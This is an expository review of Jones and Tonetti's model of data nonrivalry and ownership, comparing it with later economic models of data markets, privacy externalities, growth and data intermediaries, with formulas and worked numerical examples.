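# How Economists Received Jones and Tonetti's "Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data"

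## What Jones and Tonetti argued

The economics of data studies data as something firms collect, use, buy and sell. It asks how much another record adds to a firm's output, and who ought to own the records that people generate as they shop, drive or visit a doctor. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both of Stanford's Graduate School of Business, brought these questions into the theory of economic growth. They argued that many firms can use the same data at once, but that firms which own data sell too little of it to each other because they fear competition. If consumers owned the data instead, the economy in their model would come close to its best possible outcome.

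Jones and Tonetti (2018) had a draft of "Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data" in October 2018. Jones and Tonetti (2019) issued a revised version in September 2019 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation. The *American Economic Review* published the article in September 2020.

### Data and ideas

Economists call a good nonrival if any number of people or firms can use it at the same time without using it up. Rice is rival because whatever one person eats is gone for everyone else, but a million labelled photographs are nonrival because a thousand engineers can run their algorithms on them at once. Jones and Tonetti illustrate what is at stake by asking the reader to imagine that machinery were nonrival, so that every car worker could use the whole industry's stock of it at the same time.

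Growth theorists had already put one nonrival good, the idea, at the centre of their work. Paul Romer's 1990 growth theory depends on the fact that one blueprint can serve any number of factories. Jones and Tonetti group ideas and data together as "information", meaning everything that a string of ones and zeros can fully represent. An idea is a set of instructions for making something. Data is all other information, and it serves as a factor of production, like labour. For a self-driving car, the driving software is an idea, while the sensor readings and the recorded actions of expert drivers are data that engineers used to produce it. The distinction is sometimes unclear, and Jones and Tonetti conceded in the 2018 draft that a genome is literally a set of instructions, yet medical researchers treat it as data.

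Firms can also realistically hoard data, which they can seldom do with ideas. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who accesses it.

### From one sale to the whole economy

The model contains many firms, each the only maker of its own variety of product. Every unit that a firm sells creates one unit of data as a by-product, as each mile in a Tesla creates a record of that mile. Firm $i$ produces output $Y_i$ from data $D_i$ and labour $L_i$:

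$$Y_i = D_i^{\eta} L_i$$

The exponent $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much data matters. The firm draws its data from its own customers and from everyone else's:

$$D_i = \alpha x Y_i + (1-\alpha) B$$

Here $x$ is the fraction of its own customers' data that the firm uses, $B$ is a bundle of data from all the other firms, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on each. $B$ carries no subscript because every firm can use the same bundle at once, and this is where nonrivalry does its work. If there are $N$ similar firms and each releases a fraction $\tilde{x}$ of its data, then $B = \tilde{x} N Y_i$, and

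$$D_i = [\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\tilde{x} N]\, Y_i$$

Each firm learns only from its own customers if firms don't share data ($\tilde{x} = 0$), but if they do, the data available to each firm grows with the number of firms.

Returns to data are distinct from returns to scale. The model has diminishing returns to data because $\eta$ is below 1, so each further unit adds less output than the one before when other inputs are fixed. At the paper's baseline value of $\eta = 0.06$, these returns diminish fast. A firm that doubles its data and changes nothing else raises its output by about 4 percent ($2^{0.06} \approx 1.04$), and it has to double its data again to gain another 4 percent.

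The same equation has increasing returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs more than doubles output. Doubling labour alone already doubles output, since the new workers use the same data as the old ones. Doubling the data as well adds the extra 4 percent. Increasing returns to scale would hold for any positive $\eta$, however small, so evidence that returns to data fall quickly bears on how large the gains from sharing are, but does not by itself contradict Jones and Tonetti on returns to scale.

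For the economy as a whole, output per person is proportional to population raised to a power. With sharing, that power is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma-1} + \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how readily consumers substitute one variety for another. The left-hand term is standard in growth theory: a larger population supports more varieties, and people value variety. The right-hand term comes from data, and it exceeds $\eta$ because more data raises output, which creates more data. Take $\sigma = 4$, the paper's value. Doubling the population raises output per person by about 26 percent if firms do not share data and by about 32 percent if they do. The data term vanishes without sharing because a larger population in this model has more firms rather than bigger ones, so no single firm sees any more customers than before.

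Most of the paper's results are level effects, lasting rises in how rich the economy is. Sharing also has a growth effect: it permanently raises the growth rate, because the model's population keeps growing. With population growth of 2 percent a year, consumption per person grows by 0.79 percent a year with sharing and 0.67 percent without. The growth effect requires each firm to sell its data to more firms as the economy expands. It would survive if each firm sold to a quarter of all the others, but would disappear if each sold to only ten. In the online appendix to the published article, Jones and Tonetti checked that the growth effect comes from the nonrivalry of data. They rewrote production so that a firm has constant returns to its ideas and labour, left data nonrival, and got the same growth rate.

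### Why firms hoard and consumers sell

Jones and Tonetti compare four arrangements. The benchmark is what a hypothetical planner who cares about both consumption and privacy would choose. In the other three, firms own the data, consumers own it, or the government bans data sales to protect privacy. People in the model dislike having firms use their data, and the utility they lose rises with the square of the fraction that firms use.

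A firm that owns data bears none of that cost, so it uses all the data it has on its own customers. Selling the data to other firms brings in revenue, but it also helps competitors and so makes creative destruction (the displacement of an existing firm by a new one) more likely. The firm sells until the extra revenue no longer covers the extra risk. Most of that caution is wasted from society's point of view. When a firm in the model is displaced, a new owner takes over and the product stays on the market. The planner ignores the shareholders' loss because it is someone else's gain.

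Consumers also have no reason to care whether Tesla survives Waymo's purchase of their driving records, so they weigh only their privacy against the price on offer. They sell through a data intermediary, a business that buys data from consumers or firms and sells it to other firms. Perfect competition among intermediaries is impossible with a nonrival good, because anyone who could buy a dataset and resell it at the same price would resell it without limit. Jones and Tonetti instead assume a single intermediary that rivals could replace at almost no cost, which holds its profits at zero. The consumer then receives the sum of what all $N$ firms pay for the data, which is about as favourable an arrangement as a seller could hope for.

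Even so, consumers sell somewhat less data than the planner would like. The planner would choose $\tilde{x} = \sqrt{\eta / (\tilde{\kappa}(1-\eta))}$, where $\tilde{\kappa}$ is the weight people put on keeping data from other firms. Consumers sell $\sqrt{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$ times as much, or 87 percent of the planner's choice when $\sigma = 4$. They sell less because monopoly pricing in the goods market leads firms to value data at less than its worth to society. By the formula in Jones and Tonetti's appendix, a subsidy of about 31 percent on firms' revenue would close the gap in data sharing at the baseline values. Correcting the number of firms would require a separate subsidy.

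Jones and Tonetti assume that consumers cannot commit to sell their data to only one firm, either because the law forbids exclusive contracts or because nobody would believe the promise. Without this assumption, it would not matter who owned the data first. Ronald Coase's 1960 theorem holds that if people can bargain freely, an asset ends up in the same use whoever owns it first. A firm afraid of competitors would offer its customers money for exclusive access to their data, they would accept at the right price, and hoarding would return. This commitment problem is peculiar to nonrival goods, since a person who has sold an apple cannot sell it again.

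Jones and Tonetti are open about the purpose of the assumption and say that they could have built a model in which ownership made no difference. But much of their policy conclusion depends on it. In their model, a law that gave consumers ownership but also let them sign exclusive contracts would change very little. Consumer ownership performs well when it is combined with some barrier to exclusivity.

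### The numerical example

In the 2019 version, Jones and Tonetti put numbers into the model to see how large these forces might be. They guessed that data accounts for no more than about 5 percent of GDP, which implies an $\eta$ of roughly 0.06. They used image-recognition error rates mainly to support the shape of the equation. In the model, a firm that sells all its data adds 20 percentage points to its yearly rate of displacement, which gives it an expected life of five years. For consumers, having every firm use all their data is as bad as losing 10 percent of consumption.

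The last column of the table gives consumption-equivalent welfare, which expresses how well off people are under an arrangement as a fraction of consumption in the best possible arrangement.

| Arrangement | Own customers' data used | Data sold to other firms | Yearly growth | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 56% | 56% | 0.79% | 1 |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 0.79% | 0.995 |
| Firms own data | 100% | 13% | 0.79% | 0.925 |
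| Data sales banned | 100% | 0% | 0.67% | 0.396 |

The published article seems to have kept the pattern. Its publisher, the American Economic Association (2020), reported in a summary that firms sell 25 percent as much data as consumers would, close to the 2019 ratio of 13 to 49.

When firms own the data, consumption is about 10 percent below the planner's level. People gain some privacy because firms hoard the data, but this gain is worth only about 3 percent of consumption.

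In the example, a ban on data sales cuts consumption in half, even though doubling a firm's data adds only 4 percent to its output. The loss is this large because there are about 100,000 firms, and the model treats each firm's data as equally useful to all the others. For every unit it sells, a firm in the planner's economy can draw on some 56,000 times as much data as a firm under the ban. Raised to the power $\eta/(1-\eta)$, that ratio is about 2.

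The figure of 0.396 therefore depends on data from tens of thousands of other firms remaining useful. Jones and Tonetti think the model fits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy. With ten firms in the same formula and sharing still at 56 percent, the gain from sharing is closer to 12 percent than 100 percent. The number of firms matters much less in the comparison between consumer and firm ownership, because some sharing takes place under both and the number largely cancels out.

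Jones and Tonetti were least sure of the values for privacy and creative destruction, so they varied both between 0.02 and 0.99 (the baselines are 0.2 and 0.4) for $\eta$ of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12. Firm ownership yields slightly higher welfare in a small part of that range, where creative destruction is a weak threat and people care strongly about privacy. The lowest ratio of welfare under consumer ownership to welfare under firm ownership across all three cases is 0.993, and the average ranges from 1.029 at the lowest $\eta$ to 1.082 at the highest.

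According to the formula for firms' sales, firm owners at the baseline privacy weight would sell the planner's 56 percent only if selling everything added about 1 percentage point to their yearly rate of displacement, compared with 20 in the example. At the heaviest privacy weight, the planner wants much less sharing, and the figure is about 5 points. If selling everything adds less than this, firms sell more than the planner wants, and consumer ownership is better again. Jones and Tonetti accordingly describe the cases that favour firms as accidents of the parameters in a column for VoxEU, an economics site.

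### What the model leaves out

Jones and Tonetti warn that the example is an illustration, not a calibration to the US economy. They call their treatment of privacy ad hoc. Each person's privacy cost depends only on what firms do with that person's own data, so one consumer's sale of data can never expose another consumer. Firms in the model also cannot use data against their customers, for instance by charging more to people who are less sensitive to price or by refusing to insure the sick. Jones and Tonetti say that these considerations matter and that the paper is not a full account of the pros and cons of wide data use. They also suspect that the level effects would remain even if the returns to data were bounded.

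Two simplifications that get less attention in the paper favour consumer ownership. Consumers in the model do not shift their purchases towards firms that respect privacy, so firms that own data face no market penalty for overusing it. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the opposite assumption would be more natural and say they dropped it to simplify the algebra. The model also treats data as an automatic by-product of sales, whereas a real firm has to pay for sensors, storage and labelling. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a firm would collect less data if its customers could sell it to competitors.

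In slides from March 2020, Jones and Tonetti (2020) did list a weaker incentive to collect data among the possible drawbacks of forced sharing. They suggested that governments might require sharing only in selected cases, such as safety data after an air crash. The slides also define the paper's subject more clearly than the text does. Data in the model improves the quality of a product, and they deliberately leave out its use in helping a firm or a consumer make better-informed decisions.

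The VoxEU column restates the case as advice to legislators. Jones and Tonetti write that firms in the United States typically own data by default, and that drivers give Tesla exclusive rights to their data in partial exchange for the car. If consumers owned the data, the car would cost more, but its owner could sell the driving records to Tesla and its rivals. Tonetti also warned the American Economic Association that a privacy law that leaves data with firms but forbids them to sell it protects privacy "in a really costly way". Neither he nor Jones claimed that the kind of market they modelled already existed. When the first drafts were circulating, Jones told Walsh (2018), in *How Much Is Your Private Data Worth — and Who Should Own It?*, that people were still working out how to build one, and that blockchain might help.

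## Growth models that treat data as an aid to prediction or research

Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out the use of data to make better-informed decisions. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, built their model around that use. Maryam Farboodi is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Laura Veldkamp at Columbia University. They circulated a first draft in 2019, and the paper is now on the *Review of Economic Studies* website, without a volume or issue number. By data they mean records of transactions, which help a firm predict demand, costs or delivery times. Better predictions raise output, but a prediction can at best be perfect, and this limit accounts for much of their disagreement with Jones and Tonetti about growth.

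### Data as a forecasting tool

Each firm in the model has to choose a production technique, for instance which colour of shoe to make. The best choice keeps shifting, and the quality of the firm's goods falls with the squared distance between its choice and the best one. Every sale gives the firm a noisy signal of where the best choice will be next. In the simplest version, the expected quality $A$ of the firm's goods is

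$$A = \bar{A} - V - \sigma_u^2$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the quality that a perfect choice would give, $V$ is the variance of the firm's forecast error (the average squared error), and $\sigma_u^2$ is randomness that no data can predict.

Suppose a firm starts with an error variance of 1 and each data point has a precision (one divided by variance) of 1. Precisions add up, so the error variance after $n$ data points is $1/(1+n)$. The first 9 points reduce the variance from 1 to 0.1, and the next 90 reduce it from 0.1 to 0.01. Any further data can remove at most the remaining 0.01.

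Returns to data also diminish in Jones and Tonetti's $D^{0.06}$, but every tenfold rise in data still adds about 15 percent to output, however much data the firm already has. The table compares the two functions, with $\bar{A}$ set at 2 and no unpredictable randomness. The units are arbitrary, so only the pattern down each column matters.

| Data points | Error variance | Quality with a ceiling of 2 | $D^{0.06}$ |
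|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.14 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.32 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 1.999 | 1.51 |
| 999,999 | 0.000001 | 2.00 | 2.29 |

Data also loses value over time, because firms are forecasting a moving target. Jones and Tonetti assume that all data expires at the end of each period, which keeps their algebra simple. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, a firm accumulates a stock of knowledge $\Omega = 1/V$ and loses this fraction of it each period:

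$$1 - \frac{1}{\rho^2 + \sigma_\theta^2\,\Omega}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how persistent the best technique is and $\sigma_\theta^2$ how much it shifts. The fraction of knowledge lost rises with the stock. At the values they use for the United States (0.98 and 0.0026), a firm with an error variance of 0.01 would lose about 18 percent of its knowledge, and a firm with an error variance of 0.005 about 32 percent. A firm with very accurate forecasts therefore needs a great deal of new data just to maintain that accuracy.

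### Why young firms can have increasing returns

Growth can nevertheless accelerate early in a firm's life. More data improves the firm's goods, better goods earn more per unit, and the firm responds by producing more, which brings in more data. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this a data feedback loop and describe it as a form of increasing returns. The firm accumulates knowledge at an accelerating rate because it can expand production as it learns, which is different from increasing returns to scale. The loop is also consistent with diminishing returns to data, since with capital fixed the tenth data point still adds less than the ninth.

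The loop matters most for a data-poor firm that enters a market full of data-rich ones. Such a firm sells little, so it learns little, and it can stay small for a long time. If goods made without any data are bad enough, the firm must make a loss before it can make a profit. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its early days. A firm may give its product away to obtain data, as the makers of free apps do. When all firms start data-poor, the slow start disappears, because good products are scarce and their high prices encourage every firm to produce.

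Farboodi and Veldkamp criticise Jones and Tonetti, among others, for letting data raise productivity directly. They write that models without a prediction step "miss the tension between diminishing and increasing returns", which they consider central to the value of data. They accept this simplification for Jones and Tonetti's purpose of weighing growth against privacy.

The criticism holds for the life cycle of firms, because firms in the Jones and Tonetti model never accumulate data and so none can be stuck without it. But the model's equations do contain diminishing returns to data, increasing returns to scale and a feedback loop between output and data. They leave out how the balance between these forces changes as a firm's data grows.

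### Whether data can sustain growth

Data alone could sustain growth in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model only if both a perfect forecast made output infinite and the data available today completely determined the future. They find both conditions implausible. They reason that a society that knew tomorrow's conditions could at most produce today what it would otherwise have produced tomorrow, a finite amount.

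At a finance conference, Erik Loualiche (2020) of the University of Minnesota discussed an earlier version of *A Growth Model of the Data Economy* and asked why $\bar{A}$, the model's ceiling, should be bounded and how data differs from research and development. If $\bar{A}$ is a firm's short-run productivity, he noted, data in the model mostly helps firms estimate demand. If it is a theoretical limit like the speed of light, the model leaves more room for growth but is hard to match to real figures.

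The 2026 text includes an exception for research that partly answers his point. In this version, Farboodi and Veldkamp assume that a better forecast lets a firm improve its product more in each period. The firm keeps every past improvement, so gains that are finite in each period add up without limit. They add that this version makes sense only if information from transactions can lead to technologies that sustain growth.

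To estimate how much data is worth, they fitted the version without research to the US economy from 2003 to 2018. They measured forecast errors by comparing public companies' sales forecasts with their actual sales. They chose the remaining parameters to match GDP, an official estimate of firms' investment in their own data, and an estimate of how strongly uncertainty discourages investment. By their calculation, official GDP was 3 to 6 percent too low in those years, because customers give firms data as well as money in exchange for goods, and the statistics count only the money.

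Without data, GDP would have been 12 percent lower in 2003 and 22 percent lower in 2018. With infinite data, it would have been almost 30 percent higher in 2003 but only 12 percent higher in 2018. These figures imply that US firms had obtained under a third of the possible gain from data in 2003 and about two-thirds in 2018. However, the calibration cannot show that returns to data are bounded, because the fitted equation already has a ceiling on them.

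### How far the two models disagree about growth

Farboodi and Veldkamp drew a sharper contrast with Jones and Tonetti in the first draft of *A Growth Model of the Data Economy* (2019), where they wrote that the long-run predictions "reverse" once data is treated as information, with stagnation in place of growth. But growth in Jones and Tonetti's model is proportional to population growth, so if the population is constant, consumption per person does not grow in the long run there either.

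The models do differ when the population grows. If there were a limit to what data can do, the effect of data sharing on growth in Jones and Tonetti's example would fade, and growth would come only from a wider variety of products.

Jones and Tonetti describe the two papers as complementary and say they chose their production function for convenience. They suspect that the level effects would remain if returns were bounded, and they are probably right, but the size of the gain from sharing would then depend on how much data firms already have. In their example, moving from firm to consumer ownership nearly quadruples the data that firms share, which raises output per person by about 9 percent at any scale. With the ceiling of 2 used in the table above, quadrupling a firm's data raises quality by about 4 percent if the firm has 9 data points, but by only 0.04 percent if it has 999.

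Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the loss from banning data sales is harder to reconcile with a ceiling on the returns to data. In their example, lifting the ban doubles consumption. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's calibration, going from no data to infinite data raises GDP by less than 50 percent. The comparison is rough, because the calibration leaves out trade in data and Jones and Tonetti did not fit their example to the US economy. Still, it suggests that the large loss from a ban depends on unbounded returns.

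### Why firms hoard data in one model and not in the other

Farboodi and Veldkamp find that in the long run the market produces and trades the socially best amount of data, even though firms own it. Their result differs from Jones and Tonetti's because they make a different assumption about what a firm loses when it sells data.

Both models need a loss of this kind. Veldkamp and Chung (2024) explain in their review of the field, *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, that without it competitive firms would sell unlimited amounts of data at any positive price, and the market would have no equilibrium. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm that sells data is more likely to be displaced. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's, it loses a fraction $\iota$ of the data it sells. If $\iota$ is 0.25, a firm that sells 40 data points loses 10 of them.

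A planner ignores displacement but counts the data a seller loses, because society loses it too. The planner would therefore be exactly as cautious about selling data as the firm is, so the market outcome is efficient.

Farboodi and Veldkamp say that $\iota$ could represent lost market power, privacy regulation or transaction costs. Their efficiency result fits transaction costs best. If the seller instead loses customers to the buyer, much of its loss is the buyer's gain, and a planner would not count that part of the loss. Firms would then hoard data for the reason Jones and Tonetti gave.

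The two losses also depend differently on the number of buyers. Farboodi and Veldkamp's seller loses data with every copy it sells, so it loses as much by selling one data point to forty buyers as by selling forty points to one buyer. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm's risk of displacement depends on the fraction of its data that it sells, so the risk is the same whether it supplies ten firms or 100,000. This makes the gains from nonrivalry much larger in Jones and Tonetti's model.

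In slides for *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp call data "semi-rival" because its value declines when a firm sells it. Their earlier draft, from 2019, let only one firm use each piece of data. They conceded in a footnote that this was "not true to the idea that data is a non-rival good" and referred readers to Jones and Tonetti for a model with shared use.

The efficiency result also fails if firms use data to take business from each other. Farboodi and Veldkamp examine a case in which better forecasts by some firms lower the value of what others sell, as when one shop's targeted advertising draws customers away from the rest. At the extreme, the gains and losses cancel out and data has no social value. Firms ignore the harm they do to others, so they invest too much capital and produce too much data.

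Competition for customers thus makes firms share too little data in Jones and Tonetti's model, whereas in this model it makes them produce too much data, and other firms bear the loss.

### Data as an input to research

Veldkamp and Chung distinguish models in which data improves business processes, models in which it contributes to ideas and research, and models in which analysts must first turn it into usable knowledge. They put Jones and Tonetti's model in the second group because productivity in it rises without limit as data increases. But in the model's equations, labour alone creates new products, and firms use data only to make existing ones.

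Lin William Cong of Cornell University and his co-authors therefore treat Jones and Tonetti's as a model of production, and put data into research themselves. In Cong, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*, firms invent new products by combining researchers with data that they buy from consumers:

$$\dot{N} = \epsilon N^{\zeta} (\varphi L)^{\xi} L_R^{1-\xi}$$

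$N$ is the number of products invented so far, and $\dot{N}$ is the rate at which new ones appear. Each of $L$ people sells an amount of data $\varphi$, and $L_R$ is the number of researchers. The parameter $\xi$ is the weight on data, $\epsilon$ measures the efficiency of research, and the exponent $\zeta$ measures how much past inventions help with new ones. The data expires immediately, but the inventions remain. Because $\zeta$ is below 1, a given growth rate becomes harder to maintain as inventions accumulate. Long-run growth is again proportional to population growth, so it stops if the population is constant.

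Consumers in this model own their data and consider their privacy when they sell it, yet the economy uses too much data. Cong and colleagues trace the problem to the labour market. Inventors charge monopoly prices for their products, which other firms use as inputs, so those firms buy less of the inputs and hire more workers. This leaves too few people in research, and inventing firms compensate by using more data. With the paper's parameter values, the market uses four to five times as much data as a planner would. Giving consumers ownership cannot correct this overuse, because it results from the shortage of researchers.

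Cong and colleagues also considered firms that resell old data to newcomers. Unless the threat of displacement is extreme, these firms sell more data than is socially best instead of hoarding it. A tax on data does not help, since it slows the economy for a time without bringing workers back into research. Cong and colleagues prefer to subsidise researchers' wages or the profits of the firms that invent and make the new inputs.

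Cong, Wei and colleagues (2021) find the opposite problem in a related model, where consumers sell too little data. Their paper, *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data*, was published in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* in 2022. Firms in the model use the same data for both production and research, and $\zeta$ equals 1, so the economy can grow even with a constant population. Consumers sell too little partly because nobody pays them for the help that today's inventions give to future inventors. Monopoly pricing also lowers what firms will pay for data, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. In this model, the shortage of data reduces the growth rate itself.

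Whether better use of data can raise growth permanently therefore depends heavily on the value of $\zeta$. The two models also differ in how firms use data and in who buys it, so $\zeta$ may not be the only reason that one has too much data and the other too little. Cong and colleagues find that if firms use data only in production, there is a level effect but no growth effect, even when $\zeta$ equals 1.

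Cong and colleagues also point out that Jones and Tonetti's assumption about privacy helps data grow in their model. People's discomfort depends on the fraction of their data that firms use, so the quantity can rise forever without making anyone more uncomfortable. Cong and colleagues make discomfort depend on the quantity, and the amount of data each person sells eventually stops rising. Research can still sustain growth, because an invention based on personal data can be reused without revealing anything more about the person.

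To correct the shortage, Cong and colleagues propose subsidising the revenue of both producers and innovators. If consumers substitute between products as readily as Jones and Tonetti assume, the subsidy to producers would be a third of their revenue. The government could instead subsidise researchers' wages and both groups' purchases of data. Wage subsidies for researchers are among the remedies in both of Cong's models, but subsidising data would be a mistake in the model where firms already use too much of it.

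Data has a far larger effect on growth if it allows machines to replace workers. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model an economy in which capital or labour can perform each task, and performing a task creates data that makes capital better at it. They distinguish their model from the earlier ones of Jones and Tonetti and of Farboodi and Veldkamp because firms can copy a trained AI system at scale and its training data does not lose value over time. If capital can also accumulate, growth becomes explosive within a finite time, even with steeply diminishing returns to data, while wages eventually stagnate.

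The market outcome in this model is generally inefficient, unlike the steady state of Farboodi and Veldkamp's basic model. Firms ignore what their production adds to the economy's stock of data, so they collect the wrong mix. Farboodi and colleagues find that when tasks are poor substitutes, a planner would initially direct more capital to the tasks with the least data, because those tasks hold back the rest of the economy.

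## Privacy spillovers and the price consumers get for data

In their VoxEU column, Jones and Tonetti argued that people who owned their data "would respect their own privacy". Consumer ownership does well in their model partly because they also assume that one person's sale never exposes anyone else and that sellers receive everything firms are willing to pay. Theorists of data markets have questioned both assumptions.

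### When one person's sale exposes another

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model a market in which users already own their data, and find that users may sell too much of it for too little. The cause is a data externality: one person's data reveals something about other consumers, which harms them. Cong and colleagues also found overuse under consumer ownership but attributed it to a shortage of researchers, while Farboodi and Veldkamp attributed excess data to firms taking business from each other.

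The paper directly challenges Jones and Tonetti's conclusion but does not work through their model. Acemoglu and colleagues cite "Jones et al. 2018" among works claiming that markets share too little data. The only entry under Jones in their reference list is Jones and Tonetti's published article, so they almost certainly meant a draft of it.

In their model, a platform tries to predict each user's type, meaning a personal characteristic such as her tastes. Leaked information about a user is how much the platform's data, whether from her or from others, reduces the mean squared error of its prediction. For each unit of leaked information about user $i$, the platform gains 1 and the user loses $v_i$. A better prediction therefore makes the two better off in total if $v_i$ is below 1 and worse off if it is above 1.

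Take two users whose types each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Each user's record is her type plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. User 1 cares little about privacy ($v_1 = 0.5$) and user 2 cares a lot ($v_2 = 2$). If other people's sales have already leaked an amount $E$ about a user, her own sale leaks a further

$$\frac{(1-E)^2}{2-E}$$

When nobody else has sold, $E$ is 0 and user 2's sale leaks 0.50 about her. If user 1 has already sold, that sale has leaked $0.9^2/2 = 0.405$ about user 2, and her own sale leaks only another 0.22.

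The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it pays each user just enough to cover the additional privacy loss from her own sale. User 2's price is 1.00 if user 1 keeps her record and 0.44 if user 1 sells it. User 2's sale likewise lowers user 1's price from 0.25 to 0.11. The table gives the four possible outcomes. Total surplus is the platform's gain minus both users' privacy losses. Payments cancel out because the platform's cost is the users' income.

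| Who sells | Leaked about user 1 | Leaked about user 2 | Platform pays | Platform's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 1 only | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.66 | −0.16 |
| User 2 only | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.31 |

The platform earns the most by buying data from both users, which is the worst outcome for the group. Closing the market would raise total surplus from −0.31 to 0, and no other arrangement in the table does better. User 2 ends up 0.81 worse off than if there were no market, even after she is paid. She would lose the same 0.81 by refusing to sell, because user 1's record would still reveal information about her. Acemoglu and colleagues warn against taking a market price, such as the 0.44 she accepts, as evidence that users care little about privacy.

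Total surplus would be negative even without Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that the platform gets the equilibrium it prefers. The assumption matters because, at prices of 0.11 and 0.44, both users would refuse to sell if each expected the other to refuse. But the platform could ensure that user 1 sells by paying her slightly more than 0.25. It would then do best to buy only her record, and total surplus would be about −0.16.

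### When the market works after all

The market is efficient, meaning it maximizes total surplus, if nobody with a $v$ above 1 has data correlated with anyone else's. If the data in the example were uncorrelated, user 1 would sell for 0.25, user 2 would keep her data, and total surplus would be 0.25.

It is also efficient if every user's $v$ is 1 or less, although users may end up worse off. Suppose user 2's $v$ were 0.8 and the correlation were again 0.9. It is efficient for both users to sell, and both do, for a total surplus of about 0.44. But leakage still lowers their prices, to 0.11 and 0.18, so both are worse off than with no market and the platform gains more than the total surplus.

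The problem can arise even when both users care about privacy. If both had the same $v$, the platform could still buy both records for any $v$ up to about 2.8, because each user's sale lowers the other's price. Above that level neither sells, which is again efficient.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite independent work by Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Tan Gan, *The Economics of Social Data* (2019), which also includes data externalities. In its model, users are all alike, and firms use the data to charge different people different prices. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan also ask whether a platform would collect the data anonymously.

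### How much leakage would change Jones and Tonetti's result

In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumers sell 87 percent of the data that a planner would choose. Leakage pushes the other way, so a little of it would actually help. Suppose that a share $s$ of the privacy harm from each sale falls on other people, that sellers ignore this part, and that the total harm is unchanged. At the baseline values, consumers would then sell

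$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75}{1-s}}$$

times as much as the planner would choose. The two errors cancel when $s$ is 25 percent. If half the harm falls on others, consumers sell about 22 percent too much.

Selling too much data may be no worse than the hoarding that occurs when firms own it. If people ignored privacy entirely and sold everything, welfare would be roughly 3 percent below the planner's level by Jones and Tonetti's formulas, compared with 7.5 percent below it under firm ownership. But this ranking depends on their guess that the privacy harm from full use of everyone's data is as bad as losing 10 percent of consumption. If the harm were equivalent to losing around 14 percent, selling everything would be worse than firm ownership.

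So leakage more easily overturns the claim that consumer ownership is nearly optimal than the claim that it beats firm ownership. The calculation is only a rough guide, since it leaves out how each sale lowers the next seller's price.

### Competition, taxes and mediators

More competition between platforms may raise the low price of data, but it can also split up users who would get a better service together. In Acemoglu and colleagues' version with two platforms, each user joins one of them and benefits from having more people on it. A rival can then attract users who want to get away from others whose data reveals too much about them. Competition can make the market inefficient even when everybody's $v$ is below 1, a case in which a single platform would not reduce total surplus.

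The best outcome can survive competition if the benefits of a large platform are strong enough, because everyone might otherwise move to the rival together. But inefficient outcomes are still possible then, so competition does not reliably solve the problem.

A tax on data sales could restore the best outcome if the government set a separate rate for each person so that the tax blocked only harmful sales. The government would have to know how much each person values privacy and which other people her data exposes. A uniform tax requires less information, and a high enough rate would help in the two-user example by closing the market. In other cases, it could also block sales that do more good than harm.

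Acemoglu and colleagues prefer to have a trusted mediator collect everyone's records and transform them before passing any on. The mediator removes whatever a seller's record reveals about people who chose not to sell. This differs from anonymizing data, which hides the seller's identity. With this scheme, total surplus can never fall below zero, so it is at least as good as closing the market.

The mediator needs the records of people who refuse to sell to work out what to remove, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not trust it. Also, the more alike two people are, the less remains of one person's record after the mediator removes what the record reveals about the other. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a simpler rule that might achieve much of the same effect by letting each person decide whether firms may use other people's data to choose the advertisements and services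 that person receives.

### Why rival buyers may not bid up the price

Consumers can get a poor price even if their data reveals nothing about anyone else. In *Competing Data Intermediaries* (2021), Shota Ichihashi studies intermediaries that buy data from a consumer and sell it to a firm. He cites Jones and Tonetti, who cite an earlier version of his paper, titled "Non-Competing Data Intermediaries".

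Suppose a consumer's data is worth 10 to the firm and its use costs her 4. If data were rival, she could sell it to only one intermediary. The intermediaries would outbid each other until one paid her 10, and she would keep the whole surplus of 6.

Suppose instead that she can sell the same data twice. One intermediary offers her 4, just enough to cover her loss, and plans to resell the data for 10. A second intermediary considers offering 5. She would accept both offers, since her loss depends on what the firm learns and so remains 4. But both intermediaries would then hold identical data, and competition between them would drive the resale price to zero. The second intermediary foresees this and does not bid. The consumer gets 4, for a net gain of zero, and the first intermediary keeps 6.

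Ichihashi's model bears on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the threat of replacement keeps their intermediary's profits at zero. In his model, a rival that offers consumers more acquires a second copy of the data instead of replacing the incumbent, and the data is worth nothing once two sellers have it.

The result does not always hold. In some equilibria, intermediaries choose their offers at random, and in the ones that Ichihashi examines, the consumer gets at most half of the surplus, or 3 in the example. Competition also helps the consumer when the services that intermediaries offer in exchange for data are close substitutes. Someone who already has one map app gains little from another, so she gives her location only to the better one. And if the firm's use of the data benefits the consumer, a lone intermediary could charge her a fee for that benefit, but rivals would undercut the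 fee until it disappeared.

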